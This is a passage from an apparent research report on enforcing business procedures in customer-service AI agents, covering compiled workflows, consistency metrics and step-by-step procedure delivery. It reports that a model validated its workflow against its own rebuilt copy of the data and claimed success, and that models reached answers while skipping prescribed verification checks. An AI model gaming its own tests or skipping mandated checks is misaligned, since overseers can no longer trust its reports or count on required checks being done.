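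The scores also don't compare a model working alone with the same model inside a coded procedure. A better model improves both. If it nearly always checks identity before paying, a gate that enforces the check will rarely block a payment, and keeping it is little burden to the shop. Better models are therefore a strong reason to remove steps that only made up for a model's weakness, but a poor reason to remove a gate that enforces a rule the company is sure of. A gate does harm when its rule is wrong for the case, and the loss is greater with a stronger model, which might have found the right answer without the gate.

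## The case for having a model write the procedure once

A company can have a model turn its returns policy into a program, test the program, and then run it as ordinary software, so the model doesn't have to reread the policy for every customer. Trooskens and colleagues argue for these compiled workflows in *Compiled AI*, published in April 2026, observing that many business workflows "require intelligence to design but not to execute repeatedly".

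To write the kettle shop's four-line policy as code, the model has to judge whether the thirtieth day counts, whether the $100 includes postage, and what to do about a box that the courier tore. After that, each case takes only a little arithmetic. An agent that re-derives the procedure has to answer those questions for each customer, and might not always answer them the same way. With a compiled workflow, the shop can read the model's answers in the code and correct them before they affect anyone.

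The shop also doesn't need a programmer to write each procedure, and it can ask the model for a new version when the policy changes. Sutton's warning about hand-built steps applies less here, because a better model can write a better program.

A familiar precedent is a model that translates a question into a database query, which the database then runs without the model. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) describe a similar pattern they reached independently while looking for ways to keep private data away from models. In their example, a model sees only a short description of a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and uses it to write a few lines of code that rank the species by the damage they caused. The user checks the code, keeps it, and can run it on next year's table without the model.

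### From a specification to working code

Trooskens and colleagues define compiled AI by three properties. First, the model writes the workflow once instead of working it out for each case. Second, code alone then decides which step runs next, though it may make bounded model calls. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, leave a model free to reason within steps. Third, every program must pass four checks before the company uses it.

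The process starts with a specification, a structured text file that lists the inputs, steps and rules. Software matches the specification to a template with tested code for that type of workflow, and to ready-made modules for jobs such as querying a database or sending a notification. The software also adds any legal constraints, such as US rules on health data, to the model's prompt. The model then writes only the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. At the kettle shop, modules would supply the order lookup and the refund, and the model would write little more than the comparisons with 30 days and $100. Because it writes so little code, the model has few opportunities to use a database field or tool that doesn't exist.

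The finished program then goes through the checks in order. The examples in the last column are for the kettle shop.

| Check | What it does | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Scans the code for known weaknesses and exposed passwords | Text typed by a customer could run as a database command |
| Syntax | Parses the code and checks its data types | The code compares a price with a word |
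| Execution | Runs the code on test inputs in an isolated environment | The program crashes if an order has no delivery date |
| Accuracy | Compares the results with known correct answers | The program pays a refund on day 31 |

If the program fails a check, the system returns the errors to the model, which rewrites the code. The software that Trooskens and colleagues published allows up to five attempts, and its diagram sends each new version back to the security check. The pseudocode in their paper, taken literally, would instead move a rewritten program on to the next check without repeating the one it had failed. A company building its own version should follow the diagram.

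A program can pass the checks and still be unsafe. In a separate test, the security check missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, though it raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. Only the accuracy check tests whether the program does what the company wants, and it needs cases whose correct results the company already knows.

### The function-calling experiment

Trooskens and colleagues first tested the approach on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each task is a request in ordinary language, and the system must choose the right function and fill in its parameters, much as an agent does when it makes a tool call. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code, and the compiled system completed 384 tasks, or 96%.

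Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, the fragments of text that providers count when charging for a model's work, and running it used none. Asking the model directly used 552 tokens each time, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 cases (9,600 ÷ 552 ≈ 17.4). At 1,000 cases, it would use 57 times fewer. The code typically responded in 4.5 milliseconds, against about two seconds for the model, and always gave the same output for the same input, which the model did 95% of the time. Trooskens and colleagues estimate that handling a million cases a month would cost $555 with the code instead of $22,000 with the model, excluding the work of writing specifications and maintaining the code.

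Only the accuracy check caught the 16 failures before deployment, because the programs were valid code that ran without crashing but gave wrong results. A company without known correct answers to test against would have put them into service and might not have noticed. Even with the check, a company would have needed a person or an agent to handle the tasks that the model couldn't compile.

The savings depend on the same task recurring. Trooskens and colleagues count 16 failures in 400 compilations, so the system apparently wrote separate code for each task. The figure for 1,000 cases is therefore a projection, and the experiment doesn't show whether code written for one customer's request would work when the next customer words it differently.

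The generated code was also more complicated than code written by people, averaging 23.8 against 8 on a standard measure of how many separate paths run through a program. That weakens one of the advantages of compiling, because the shop can correct the model's interpretation only if someone can follow the code.

### The invoice experiment

The other experiment used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of companies, with varied layouts and badly scanned text. The system had to find key fields, such as the invoice number and total, and the individual items billed. Trooskens and colleagues compared code that used only fixed text patterns, code that made bounded model calls, and a model working directly on each invoice.

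| System | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The rules did worst on fields that take some understanding to find, getting only about 10% of customer names and 9% of amounts correct. With bounded calls, the code matched the model working alone on key fields. It was usually faster, but about one run in ten needed retries, and the slowest took three minutes. These delays raised its average time to more than ten seconds, which a customer waiting in a chat would notice.

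This result is more relevant to customer service than the 96% on function calls, because a customer's message is more like a badly scanned invoice than a tidy list of parameters. The kettle shop would struggle to write a rule for every way of describing an unopened box. "It's still in the plastic" probably means sealed, while "I only had a quick look" probably doesn't. The invoice results suggest that the shop still needs a model to read such messages, but not to run the refund.

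One key field in five was still incorrect. Unlike an invoice reader, though, the shop can ask the customer whether the box is sealed before it pays.

Trooskens and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that companies should use code alone when every step has a well-defined answer, add bounded calls when the workflow is clear but some steps require interpretation, and reserve agents for tasks whose workflow nobody knows in advance. They think most business workflows need code with bounded calls.

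### An insurance approval

The paper illustrates this division of labour with a request for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. An insurer has to decide from a patient's medical notes whether to cover it. A model reads the notes and fills in a form with four entries: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the latest A1C (a measure of blood sugar), the body mass index or BMI, and whether an earlier treatment has failed. Code then applies the coverage rule, which amounts to this:

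```
if type_2_diabetes:                            approve
elif bmi >= 30 and earlier_treatment_failed:   approve
else:                                          deny
```

If a patient without diabetes has a BMI of 32 and has already tried another treatment without success, the model extracts those facts. The code then approves the drug under the second line and logs the decision with the version number of the rule. The model can misread the notes, but it can't make an exception for a sympathetic patient.

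The code printed in the paper differs from its specification in one respect. The specification calls for a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the program instead checks the A1C and sends the case to a person if that value is implausible. The decision uses the BMI but not the A1C. If the model misread a BMI of 26.0 as 260, the program would approve a request from a patient whose earlier treatment had failed, although the rule would deny it at the correct BMI. The BMI check would have caught that error, but neither check would catch 26 misread as 36.

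This illustration shows how a program can look sensible and handle ordinary cases correctly while omitting a safeguard. The accuracy check would expose the problem only if someone had included a case with an impossible BMI. The program wasn't used in the experiments, so it doesn't show that the four checks failed.

The form allows only "yes" or "no" for whether an earlier treatment failed. If the notes don't mention one, the model will probably enter "no", and the code may deny a request that a phone call could have settled. A "not stated" option, like the one on the kettle shop's form, would avoid this.

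### Procedures saved from earlier runs

Some companies have no written specification to compile, but do have records of cases their agents or staff have handled. The simplest way to use these records is to save the plans that worked. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) stored an agent's successful plans with names and numbers removed. For each new request, a cheap model picks out a keyword. If the keyword matches a stored plan, a small model adapts that plan to the new details. Otherwise, a large model writes a new one. Compared with always using the large model, this halved the cost across their tests and kept about 97% of the accuracy.

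A saved plan can fail when the system retrieves it for a different kind of case. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on questions about company finances, accuracy was 85.5% when keywords had to match exactly. With looser matching, the system reused plans more often, but accuracy fell to 77%. The kettle shop might make the same mistake if it applied its plan for unwanted kettles to broken ones.

A stored skill is a set of written instructions drawn from an earlier run. The agent reads them before it starts, but the model still decides each step. *FlashScript* (2026) compares this with turning the earlier run into a program that calls a model only at set points. On 120 data-analysis tasks, the programs were correct every time and used about 70 times fewer input tokens than an agent with a skill. When the researchers combined tasks, the agent's accuracy fell to 23%. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a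 small model, and a stronger one might follow a skill more reliably.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis et al., 2026) tested whether such programs work on new data. An agent operated simulated phone apps to handle requests such as moving a wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and turning off the others. For each of three kinds of request, a model then read records of 14 to 17 successful runs and wrote a workflow. On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent 29 times. The workflows' median cost was 98 times lower, though the agent cost less than a quarter of a cent per run. A workflow recovered the cost of making the records and compiling them after 31 to 50 runs.

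This partly fills the gap in the function-calling experiment, because the same program handled different users, dates and databases. But the records included every form of request in the test. When the model saw only one record, the alarm workflow solved four of ten cases and another workflow solved two, because the model had mistaken the details of one case for the general rule. Three records were enough for these simple requests. The kettle shop would have a harder time, because a model could not learn from any number of $64 refunds that refunds over $100 need a manager.

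The model's own checks can also mislead. In an early trial by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the model rebuilt a list of musicians from the records, tested its workflow on that copy instead of the real app, and reported that the workflow was correct. The researchers then specified that workflows must use the real system.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a more cautious process that Microsoft uses for faults in its cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs, nearly all with the same actions, the system can set the steps in advance and use the model only to interpret information. After 50 more successes and a human review, code can replace the model completely. Within eight months, code alone handled about 45% of runs, and the agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%. The study had no control group, so the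 system may have improved for other reasons.

Customer service also lacks a test of success as clear as whether a repaired network works again. A customer who gets a refund against the rules will probably still be satisfied, so a shop that counted satisfied customers as successes could turn an agent's repeated mistake into permanent code.

In *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce had models draft a procedure for each kind of request from up to 100 or so transcripts of conversations between customers and staff. An agent then followed each procedure with simulated customers. It handled about 61% of situations correctly with procedures from the best drafting method, compared with 97% with the original procedures.

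Much of the loss came from the transcripts, in which staff had skipped, merged or reordered steps. With artificial transcripts that followed the rules exactly, the best result rose to about 92%. The models also made mistakes. Where a customer could give either a full name or an account ID, the models often kept only one option, so a customer who couldn't provide it got stuck. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but they couldn't recover a rule that never appeared in the transcripts.

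*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) proposes selecting a small, varied set of transcripts that together cover every kind of request. But when Choubey and colleagues picked the most varied transcripts about the same request, the workflows got worse, because unusual conversations often contained staff errors. A company would do better to use transcripts for a first draft and have someone who knows the policy correct it.

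### What compiling leaves to the company

The company still has to get the specification right. If the kettle shop mistakenly counts its 30 days from the order date, it will probably use the same date to set the expected answers for the accuracy check. The program will then pass all four checks and give every customer too little time. Trooskens and colleagues accept that specifying a workflow often takes several rounds of revision.

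XY, a company that automates healthcare administration, tries to make this easier. Its engineers explained the process in a post for Temporal (2026), whose software runs their workflows. A customer describes a task in ordinary language, and a model drafts the steps. The customer then tests the workflow one step at a time, and the model rewrites any step the customer rejects. This testing should help people notice a wrong step, but it's less likely to reveal a missing one.

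There is also little evidence yet on conversations. Neither experiment in *Compiled AI* included a customer who could ask another question, change their mind or misunderstand a reply. Trooskens and colleagues chose those tests over *τ-bench* to compare tidy inputs with messy ones. García-Carrasco and colleagues didn't test interaction with users either. A compiled refund workflow would have to cope when the customer stops halfway through to ask about another product.

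*Compiled AI* has two lead authors, both of whom work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the product, and so have a commercial interest in the results. García-Carrasco and colleagues at the University of Alicante, who declare no competing interests, also found large savings after a few dozen runs. This makes the cost claim more credible, at least for requests that arrive complete and in a familiar form.

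## Does the same case get the same treatment?

Suppose two customers send the kettle shop the same message about the same $64 kettle, and both kettles arrived on the same day. Code will give both customers the same answer if it receives the same facts. A model working from the policy text might refund one customer at once and ask the other whether the box is still sealed. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of one case produce the same result or follow the same steps, and it should be the clearest advantage of a fixed procedure.

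### Why two runs can differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to asking about the seal and 20% to going straight to the refund. At a temperature of 1, the agent will skip the question for about one customer in five. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likeliest token, so the agent should ask every customer.

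*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently small models place medical orders, such as tests and prescriptions. The researchers ran each task five times with identical inputs. Qwen3-4B placed orders in 20 tasks. Its orders varied between runs in 3 of those tasks at a temperature of 0.05, and in 10 at 0.7. At exactly zero, on the researchers' own computers, every run came out the same.

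A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't count on getting the same output for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

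Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this changing load is the main cause of variation at temperature zero, and the software developer Willison (2025) found the argument convincing. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. After engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies matched, though the model ran more slowly.

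A shop that controlled its own servers could make a model give identical replies to identical messages. That would help engineers reproduce a fault, but it wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because two customers rarely send the same message. One might write "I haven't used it" and another "it's just been sitting in the hall", and the model could refund the first and question the second every time.

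The wording of instructions matters less than it used to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for each of their test tasks in five ways without changing the meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on airline customer service, but several models' accuracy dropped markedly on open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage a misunderstanding can do.

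The earlier conversation can also change the answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 26 models from four companies, describes models that reverse a decision when software gives them their own previous output, though the effect differed sharply between models. A customer who returns the day after a refusal might therefore get a refund without offering any new facts.

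### Measuring consistency

Average scores are little help in judging whether the same case gets the same treatment, because they can stay stable while individual customers get different answers. *MemCode* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature zero on the same 1,540 questions, and the number of correct answers varied by only 13. More than 13 answers may have changed, since a question that went from right to wrong would offset one that went from wrong to right. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated 100 customer complaints five times each with three models and found that average fairness scores hardly changed. Such stable averages are useful for comparing models.

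Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds on individual cases. It is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. If the agent's success rate on one task is *p*, its chance of succeeding in all *k* runs of that task is *p* to the power *k*.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A second agent also averages 90%, but it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its chance of eight successes in eight attempts is 100% on the easier half and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, on the harder half, so its pass^8 averages about 58%.

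Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which is higher when an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, whether right or wrong. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². This score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimous results, and an agent's overall score is the average over its tasks.

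| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first three agents would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but a company would much rather have the third, because the company can find out which kind of request always fails and send those customers to a person. The first agent might fail any customer. Rabanser and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that better models will make a separate measure of consistency unnecessary. They accept that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current models still fail, and models with the same accuracy can have very different patterns of failure.

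Outcome consistency can be misleading on its own. In the bottom row, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because *p* is 0 and (0 − 1)² is 1.

Neither measure captures what the agent did. Suppose the shop's agent refunds too much in one run and wrongly refuses a refund in the next. The test records two failures, so the outcome counts as perfectly consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. The model placed medical orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders varied between runs. In 22 of those tasks, every run failed the test. The models were small and compressed, and the researchers don't expect the rates to carry over to other models. But any test that checks only for success can miss such differences.

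### Results from repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their customer-service tasks were the 26 airline cases in *τ-bench* without known errors. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score combines consistency with how well a model copes with disturbances and judges its own chances of success. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

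Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the project's updated results. As of late November 2026, the newest models it covered were from April and May, so it had no figures for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the airline results from its pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Similarity of actions | Similarity of order |
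|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 0.760 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 0.883 | 0.815 |

The number of tasks with mixed results can be calculated from the tracker's other figures, although the tracker doesn't list it. The success rates fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so an average score of 0.829 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results.

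Much of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency came from failing the same tasks every time. By the same arithmetic, it solved at most ten of the 26 tasks even once, and seven of those only sometimes. GPT-5.5, two years later, solved at least 23, and only five of those unreliably. For customers whose requests the agent can handle at all, consistency therefore improved much more than the drop from seven mixed tasks to five, or the change from 0.761 to 0.829, suggests. GPT-5.5 still succeeded in all three runs on only 18 or 19 tasks.

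The last two columns show a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues found across the models. From one run to the next, an agent took similar actions but varied their order. This is often harmless. At the kettle shop, the agent can look up the price and the delivery date in either order, but it must check identity first. A rule on order only needs to cover the steps where order matters.

Wrong amounts matter more. The researchers had GPT-4o check the airline conversations for four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and missing identity checks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model. The share of cases without any violation rose from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 94% for GPT-5.5. Amounts are among the easiest things to handle without a model, because code can copy them from the order record.

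### Same tools, different details

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looks more closely at tool calls. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks involved simulated contacts, calendars and email.

The models chose tools more consistently than they filled in the details. Yagubyan scored tool choice by counting the changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, and the average similarity was 0.87. The score for details was the share of values that two runs had in common at each step, which averaged 0.69.

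The second score is harsher than it looks because it penalizes a difference in wording as much as a difference in the refund amount. If two runs call the refund tool with the same order number and amount but word the reason differently, they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. They would also score 0.5 if the order number and reason matched but one run refunded $64 and the other $46.

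Yagubyan found no significant link between varying details and failure, perhaps because the differences in those tasks were mostly harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. That result may not apply to customer service, where a refund amount has only one right value and Rabanser and colleagues found wrong amounts to be the main problem.

Runs failed more often when their choice of tools varied. When runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, 90% succeeded, compared with 61% when they didn't. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a run that left out a necessary tool failed automatically.

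Yagubyan's most useful result for a company is that details were less consistent when requests were unclear. The similarity of details was 0.52 for tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The choice of model made no significant difference to that score. A shop whose agent handles refunds inconsistently might therefore do better to define "unopened" in its policy than to buy a different model.

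In 60% of the cases where two runs diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps. An early difference can affect the rest of the run because the model bases each step on what has already happened. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) proposes measuring this effect by starting two runs from the same point in a task and adding up the contradictions between them over the following turns. A second model learns to predict that total, so software can estimate during a conversation how far the agent is likely to diverge. With Qwen models, the method reduced variation between runs in seven of eight settings and improved task progress in all eight.

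### What encoding can't fix

An encoded procedure can remove differences in the order of steps and in the amounts. If the model just fills in a form, sampling and server load can affect only the form's entries and the wording of the reply.

The entries can still be wrong. Suppose a refund depends on the customer's reason, and the model reads that reason correctly 97% of the time. Even if the code after that step is perfect, the result will be right only 97% of the time, plus the few cases where a wrong reading happens to lead to the right result. If the procedure depends on three facts from the customer's message, and the model reads each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all three correctly about 91% of the time (0.97³).

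Misreadings reduce consistency more when they occur at random than when they always affect the same messages. If the model has a 3% chance of misreading any message, its pass^8 is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. If it always misreads the same 3% of messages and never the others, its pass^8 is 97%.

Random misreadings are easier to reduce. One technique is self-consistency, in which the system asks the model several times and keeps the most frequent answer. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes it as a common way to improve reasoning. If three readings were independent and each right 97% of the time, the majority would be right about 99.7% of the time. But readings of the same sentence are rarely independent. If the model misreads "I only had a quick look" once, it may well do so all three times, and the majority answer will be wrong. In that case the shop would do better to have its code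 show the customer the model's reading and ask her to confirm it before the refund goes out.

How much misreading a company can tolerate depends on how much work it takes to correct the mistakes. In a study for CognoCon, a 2026 conference at Kennesaw State University, Gary J. Braswell warns that error rates as low as 10% can make an automated customer-service flow perform worse than a manual one. Suppose a member of staff needs six minutes to handle a request, the automated flow needs no staff time, and someone needs an hour to trace and undo a mistaken refund. If 10% of cases go wrong, the automated flow takes an average of six minutes of staff time per request, the same as handling requests manually. Braswell's prototype uses language-model agents to interpret messages and a fixed set of states and transitions to control what happens next. This keeps the flow predictable, but it still depends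 on the agents' interpretation.

### When different treatment is right

Some differences between customers should change the result. Whether the courier tore the box may be one of them. If the shop's policy gives members 60 days instead of 30, a member and a non-member with the same kettle should get different answers on day 40. In both cases the shop could tell either customer which fact changed the result and defend using it, which it couldn't do if the difference came from a random draw or a busy server.

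Replies can vary much more freely than decisions. In Yagubyan's runs, fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word, even when the tool calls were identical. A customer who is upset about a late birthday present should probably get a different message from one who asks a quick question about postage. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that varied steps can be an advantage, because an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better when one fails.

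It is also acceptable for an agent to settle some cases itself and send similar ones to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a system as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human. If several customers send the kettle shop unclear messages, and its agent refunds some and refers others to a manager, those referred have to wait but may well get the same refund, whereas a customer who is refused may never ask again.

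Consistent treatment can still be wrong. For example, a program might count the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. Inconsistent results at least make a problem visible. If the shop runs yesterday's messages through its agent five times and one of them gets three refunds and two refusals, someone can use that message to find which line of the policy needs to be clearer. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the program's date error, because it would give the same answer all five times.

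## Does enforcing the steps make the answers better or worse?

A company can't assume that making its agent follow the procedure will get more customers the correct result. An agent can follow every step and still give the wrong answer, or skip the checks and happen to be right.

The most detailed test of this is *One Step at a Time*, in which Schabert and Peters compared their method, which releases a procedure's instructions one at a time, with putting the whole procedure in the prompt.

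### The same procedures, given whole or in steps

The tasks came from *SOP-Bench*, a benchmark that Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) built at Amazon. A model drafted each business procedure along with its tools and test cases, and human experts checked the drafts. The researchers then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant detail and tools that looked useful but weren't needed. The tools return stored results, so unlike real business software, they never time out.

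Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, spell out thresholds and exceptions, and mark requirements with words such as "MUST" and "MAY". With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 then answered 83% of tasks correctly, up from 61%. None of the four models gained as much overall from step-by-step delivery, so a company with vague procedures should probably start by rewriting them.

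Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, then worked through the rewritten procedures in 13 business domains, for 15,475 trials. The table leaves out one domain because its many branches made it hard to tell which tools a task needed. Each arrow goes from the result with the whole procedure to the result with step-by-step delivery.

| Model | Process adherence | Ungrounded answers | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy backed by steps |
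|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | +2.3 points | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | −2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | −4.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | −3.8 points | −1.7 points |

Process adherence is how far an agent carried out the prescribed steps, measured here as the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the expected tools. An ungrounded answer is a correct answer from a trial in which the model called fewer than half of them. The last column counts correct answers, excluding ungrounded ones.

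Calling half the tools is a lenient test of adherence. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They don't rely on this stricter measure because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs, so the result depends on how researchers reconstruct the list. Neither measure checks the order of the calls or the details in them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that step-by-step delivery stops models from skipping most of a procedure, but not that it makes the stronger models complete all of it.

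### Right answers without the checks

Ungrounded answers were rare overall but common in one domain, where the agent had to verify that a business was what it claimed to be. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers in that domain were ungrounded, depending on the model.

Kimi K2.5 got 71 of the 90 verification tasks right this way, 34 of them without the prescribed checks. With step-by-step delivery it got only 54 right, but it ran the checks for all of them, so its properly supported answers rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse. Its correct answers fell from 73 to 35. Since 37 of the original 73 had been properly supported, step-by-step delivery removed the correct answers it had reached without the checks and didn't increase the number of supported ones.

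The rewriting probably encouraged the shortcuts. Once a procedure states exact thresholds, a model can often infer the answer from the details of the case. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1% after the rewrite. Giving a model one step at a time makes these shortcuts harder because it can't see the later rules. A model could still report a check it hadn't run, but these four rarely did.

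A shop might not notice ungrounded answers for a long time. If most customers ask for a refund within a month, an agent that approves refunds without looking up the delivery date will usually be right, and an ordinary accuracy test will count those refunds as successes. The fault appears when someone asks on day 45, after the refund window has closed. Where the law requires the check itself, skipping it is a failure even if the answer is right.

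Skipping a tool can occasionally help. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse domain because its barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 41% of the cases they examined. DeepSeek scored 57% there with the whole procedure because it read the barcode result from the case data instead of relying on the tool. It scored 45% when it followed the steps faithfully.

### Why the small model gained

Ministral's accuracy backed by executed steps rose by 6.5 points. Most of that gain, 4.2 points, came from a drop in ungrounded answers, as the model executed the steps instead of taking shortcuts. The other 2.3 points came from a rise in total accuracy, which could be due to chance.

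Ministral had the same procedure and tools in both conditions, but when its prompt contained the whole procedure, it often lost track of the steps or abandoned them. With a short instruction that named one tool, it didn't have to work out the next step. The larger models could mostly work that out already. Giving them one step at a time prevented shortcuts that had often led to correct answers, and they could no longer catch a mistake by comparing one step with the rest of the procedure.

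Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took more than twice as long, because the system resent the whole conversation to the model at each step. Storing the repeated text, which many providers allow, would reduce the cost.

Schabert and Peters suggest that the small model, given the procedure one step at a time, could be a cheap substitute for a large one, since Kimi K2.5 working the same way costs about 3.5 times as much per supported answer. But a shop could also give Kimi the whole procedure at once. This costs about 2.1 cents a case, compared with 1.0 for the small model, and 85.5% of cases end in a supported correct answer, compared with 67.5%. The shop would pay about six cents for each additional correct answer, which is cheap if a mistake means a wrong refund.

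The experiment can't separate the possible causes of these effects, because step-by-step delivery gave the model shorter instructions, hid the later ones and added advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. A fairer test of enforcement would present one step at a time but let the model look ahead.

### Procedures that branch

The averages hide large differences between domains. The next table shows each domain's share of tasks with a correct answer backed by steps, again comparing delivery of the whole procedure with step-by-step delivery.

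| Domain | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting spoofed traffic | 6% → 64% | 9% → 68% | 50% → 72% | 52% → 72% |
| Customer service | 58% → 70% | 85% → 69% | 92% → 88% | 82% → 76% |
| Classifying videos | 60% → 44% | 81% → 59% | 84% → 53% | 65% after 83% |

Enforcing the steps improved answers most where models had been skipping them. In the traffic domain, the average improvement was 39.8 points. Answers got worse mainly in procedures with many branches, and the largest average drop was 21.6 points, in video classification.

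Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model having to choose each branch without seeing where it leads. Suppose the kettle shop's third instruction is to refuse opened goods, and the sixth makes an exception for parcels the courier damaged. A model with the whole text can take the exception into account, but one that sees a single step at a time may refuse the customer before reaching it.

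In customer service, the domain most relevant to a shop, only the small model improved. Each model attempted each task once, and some domains had as few as 30 tasks, so the figures for any one domain are rough. Still, the drop in video classification is hard to dismiss, because all four models scored at least 16 points lower.

In an earlier pilot trial on customer service, giving the model the prompt step by step scored 14 points lower than giving it the whole prompt, partly because of a mistake in the procedure itself. The problem was in two steps that decided whether a case was resolved or needed escalating to someone else. The procedure listed the conditions for escalation first, so the model matched a case to "escalated" before considering whether it was already resolved. A second agent read the records of the failed steps and moved the "resolved" test to the top within 60 seconds. The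 gap shrank to 4 points, and the researchers traced the rest to another condition in one of the same steps.

Someone who knew only that the final answer was wrong would have had to read whole conversations to find that fault. But Schabert and Peters corrected their procedures using only the step records, and did so on the same tasks they later used for the main test. Both choices may have favoured step-by-step delivery.

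### When code chooses the next step

Code can choose which branch of a procedure to follow when the choice depends on a tool's result. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) tested this with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online orders, loan applications and telecoms. It compared an agent that had the whole procedure in its prompt with one that received a single part at a time, along with only the tools for that part. For the second agent, code used each tool's result to select the next part.

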